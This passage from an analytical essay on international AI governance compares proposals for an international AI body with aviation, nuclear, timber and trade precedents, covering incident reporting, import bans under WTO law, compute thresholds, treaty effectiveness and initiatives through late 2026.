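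### Other designs based on the same organisations

Microsoft treats ICAO as a model only for setting common standards. It uses the UN's climate panel as its example of building scientific agreement and the Financial Stability Board as its example of watching for new risks. International bodies would deal only with matters that particularly need cooperation across borders, while most governance would come from industry standards and national law.

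One of Microsoft's goals is "regulatory interoperability", meaning compatible national rules. If one set of tests satisfied many governments, the company would save money, and so would its smaller competitors. But this arrangement gives no one a clear duty to act when a state supervises its developers badly.

The World Internet Conference group prefers a platform within the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would set standards and have some power to oversee how states apply them. States might later take on binding duties through conventions. The group also recommends regular joint tests of leading models, mutual recognition of the results and a procedure for settling disputes.

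The group objects to "small cliques" of countries that write exclusive rules for access. But in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the IAIO and use trade to draw in the rest. A small club could start much sooner than a body that needed the consent of nearly 200 governments, but the countries left out would have good reason to suspect that the rules protected the members' own companies. In research on nuclear precedents, Hatz found critics who similarly warn that clubs of advanced states can entrench a global hierarchy.

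Neither side is neutral on this. Many of the World Internet Conference group's members work for Chinese companies and institutes, and China has proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Most of the IAIO's designers worked at British or American institutions, whose governments would probably be among the founders of any club.

Companies can also organise themselves. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study safety programmes that aviation and nuclear companies joined voluntarily. They argue that similar programmes could draw on AI developers' expertise without overburdening them, and address some of their advice to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

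US nuclear operators founded an industry group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects its members' plants, which they accept partly because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may have a similar but weaker incentive. A voluntary group can start quickly and update its advice often, but it cannot inspect a company that refuses to join.

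### Reporting mistakes without blame

US pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA, so reports do not go straight to the regulator that could punish the people who filed them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

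*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this system as an example of how confidentiality encourages people to report. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) draws on it to propose a worldwide database of AI incidents in finance.

The aviation system also collects reports of near misses, which are much more common than accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out at once but an accident if it burns them. Investigators can learn about the same faulty wire in either case. The paper introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled on aviation's records.

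The database's entries include a patrol robot that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that such databases cover many industries and have no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators. As a result, readers can often learn what an AI system did, but not which fault caused the behavior or whether other systems have the same fault.

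Protection from blame is easier to justify for a pilot than for an AI company. A pilot who reports a wrong turn gains little beyond avoiding a penalty, whereas a company could use the same protection to avoid paying people it had harmed. Regulators could reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly but still let victims sue. Employees could have a separate confidential channel for reports, which would be closer to the aviation system.

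Many countries don't yet require AI incident reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting rule of their own. France and Germany were among the ten, but EU law applies there. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on AI in the study's four subject areas, but only two on serious incidents.

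Even the EU's rules, which require the provider of an AI system to investigate a serious incident, do not specifically require it to report what it found, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Aviation's investigation rules call for a published report, so that an airline on another continent can check for the same fault.

### Could inspectors find the AI in a product?

Trager and colleagues want import rules to cover any AI that helped to develop a product, which is far more than inspectors could check. If a car has parts from 200 suppliers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of having used a model from an uncertified state, the probability that at least one did is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200). Customs officers would have to turn away most cars or, more likely, stop checking for AI use.

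The timber trade has a similar problem, because a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other. The Forest Stewardship Council's auditors therefore check every company that handles certified wood on its way to the shop. Trager and colleagues think this method could be adapted for AI, because developers can mark digital files to show who made them and whether anyone has altered them. They accept that governments will have to adjust their trade controls to cover software.

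Such marks would help with a model inside a product, since the importer could hand over the file and its records. If a chair's designer had asked a foreign chatbot for advice, though, the marks would be no use, because the chair contains no trace of the model. A more practical rule would cover only products that contain a model or send requests to one while in use. This would sacrifice little safety, because inspectors can test a chair without knowing who or what designed it.

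### Would the bans survive trade law?

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid members to discriminate unjustifiably between countries, but allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues list four things that WTO judges consider when they decide whether a restriction is necessary:

- the importance of the interest it protects
- how much it contributes to that aim
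- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available

They expect the bans to pass if they are effective and follow agreed international standards. They also point to a separate exception for essential security interests.

The most serious difficulty is that a milder measure is available. The IAIO would certify whole countries, so a careful company could lose its customers because its home regulator was incompetent. The company could reasonably ask importing states to test its product instead.

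A dispute about shrimp shows why this can matter. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country was not certified. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes as effective as its own, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. The same test of unjustifiable discrimination applies to safety measures as well as conservation measures.

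The IAIO could reduce the legal risk by inspecting companies from uncertified states on request. But if the best companies could qualify on their own, they would have less reason to press their government to improve its regulator, and creating that pressure is the main purpose of certifying countries.

### Writing standards before there are good tests

A technical standard for AI, such as the licence threshold of 10^24 calculations, can quickly become outdated. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for an equally capable model to a tenth, a model that once took 2 × 10^24 calculations to train would take 2 × 10^23 and would no longer require a licence.

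Developers can also shift computing from training to use. *Beyond Training* describes how a model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. In its example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training calculations might need only 10^24. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so this model would fall below the threshold.

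Regulators could test what models do instead, but a few companies hold much of the knowledge they need. Those companies and their governments do not want rivals to learn their methods through an international committee. Trager and colleagues reply that some tests, such as checking whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, reveal no secrets. For other tests, a state could recommend a standard without explaining it, much as governments share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without revealing their sources. Trager and colleagues admit that other states would find such advice less convincing.

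The companies that know the most about the tests also have the most to gain from easy ones. The Forest Stewardship Council limits companies' influence by dividing its assembly into environmental, social and economic groups with equal voting power. Trager and colleagues present it as a model for including a wide range of interests. This structure would not remove the companies' advantage in expertise, since a civil society group can vote against a weak test but may not be able to design a better one.

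### When two countries host most leading developers

Import bans work best when the excluded country needs the market more than importing countries need its products, as with Mexico's airlines and US routes. If the IAIO decertified the United States, other members would have to give up models that run much of their software. They would probably weaken the standard or ignore the audit instead. China's position is similar but less extreme, because anyone can download many of its best models.

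Trager and colleagues recognise that the most powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. National regulators would inspect their own developers, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. These concessions would make membership more attractive to the United States and China but would also make it harder for the IAIO to act against either.

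Without such concessions, the two countries might not join at all. Hatz discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one interpretation because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. In 2025 the United States threatened to retaliate against governments that supported a charge on shipping emissions, and it might well respond the same way to a ban on its AI products.

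Auditors would also struggle to catch a powerful government cheating. *Beyond Training* rates twenty methods and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The IAIO is therefore more likely to stop smaller countries from becoming havens for careless developers than to restrain the United States or China. Preventing such havens could become valuable if AI development spreads, but it would do little about faults in the models most people use now.

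### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked for every study that had measured the effects of an international treaty. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) describes the review as the first of its kind. Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?*.

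Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance succeeded, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, security and maritime affairs showed no measurable progress.

The team also compared four design features. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only one that seemed likely to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success. This suggests that the IAIO's audits would achieve little if states did not act on them.

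The review supports using trade bans less strongly than Trager and colleagues imply when they cite it. A trade treaty succeeds if it increases trade, which both sides usually want. An AI safety treaty that relied on import bans would require its members to give up trade for a different aim. The finding about enforcement is more relevant, although states may just be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to obey.

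The result for maritime treaties is a reason for caution about using shipping as a precedent, but an average over a whole field can hide rules that worked, such as MARPOL's equipment requirements for tankers. Aviation was not one of the six fields. The review also covers only a tiny share of the world's treaties, which York University puts at over 250,000, and researchers probably did not choose which treaties to study at random.

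### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The main intergovernmental initiatives on AI in general differ from the IAIO in both legal force and purpose:

| Initiative | Binding? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, for states that ratify it, once enough have done so | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Shared evidence about AI's risks and benefits |
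| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Discussion between governments and other groups |
| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | Human control of AI |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. It excludes national defence and lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A government could comply without setting any technical standard for AI models or warning other countries about a fault.

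The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The panel reviews research but does not tell governments what to do. Its reports could eventually help with standards by establishing which failures are common and which tests predict them. The World Internet Conference group wants the panel to also classify new risks and issue early warnings.

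Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from his office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Keeping humans in control is a different reason for rules than interoperability, and it only partly overlaps with preventing accidents. The part on disclosing incidents is the closest to aviation's rules, but G20 agreements do not normally bind governments, so a duty to disclose would still need a treaty or national laws.
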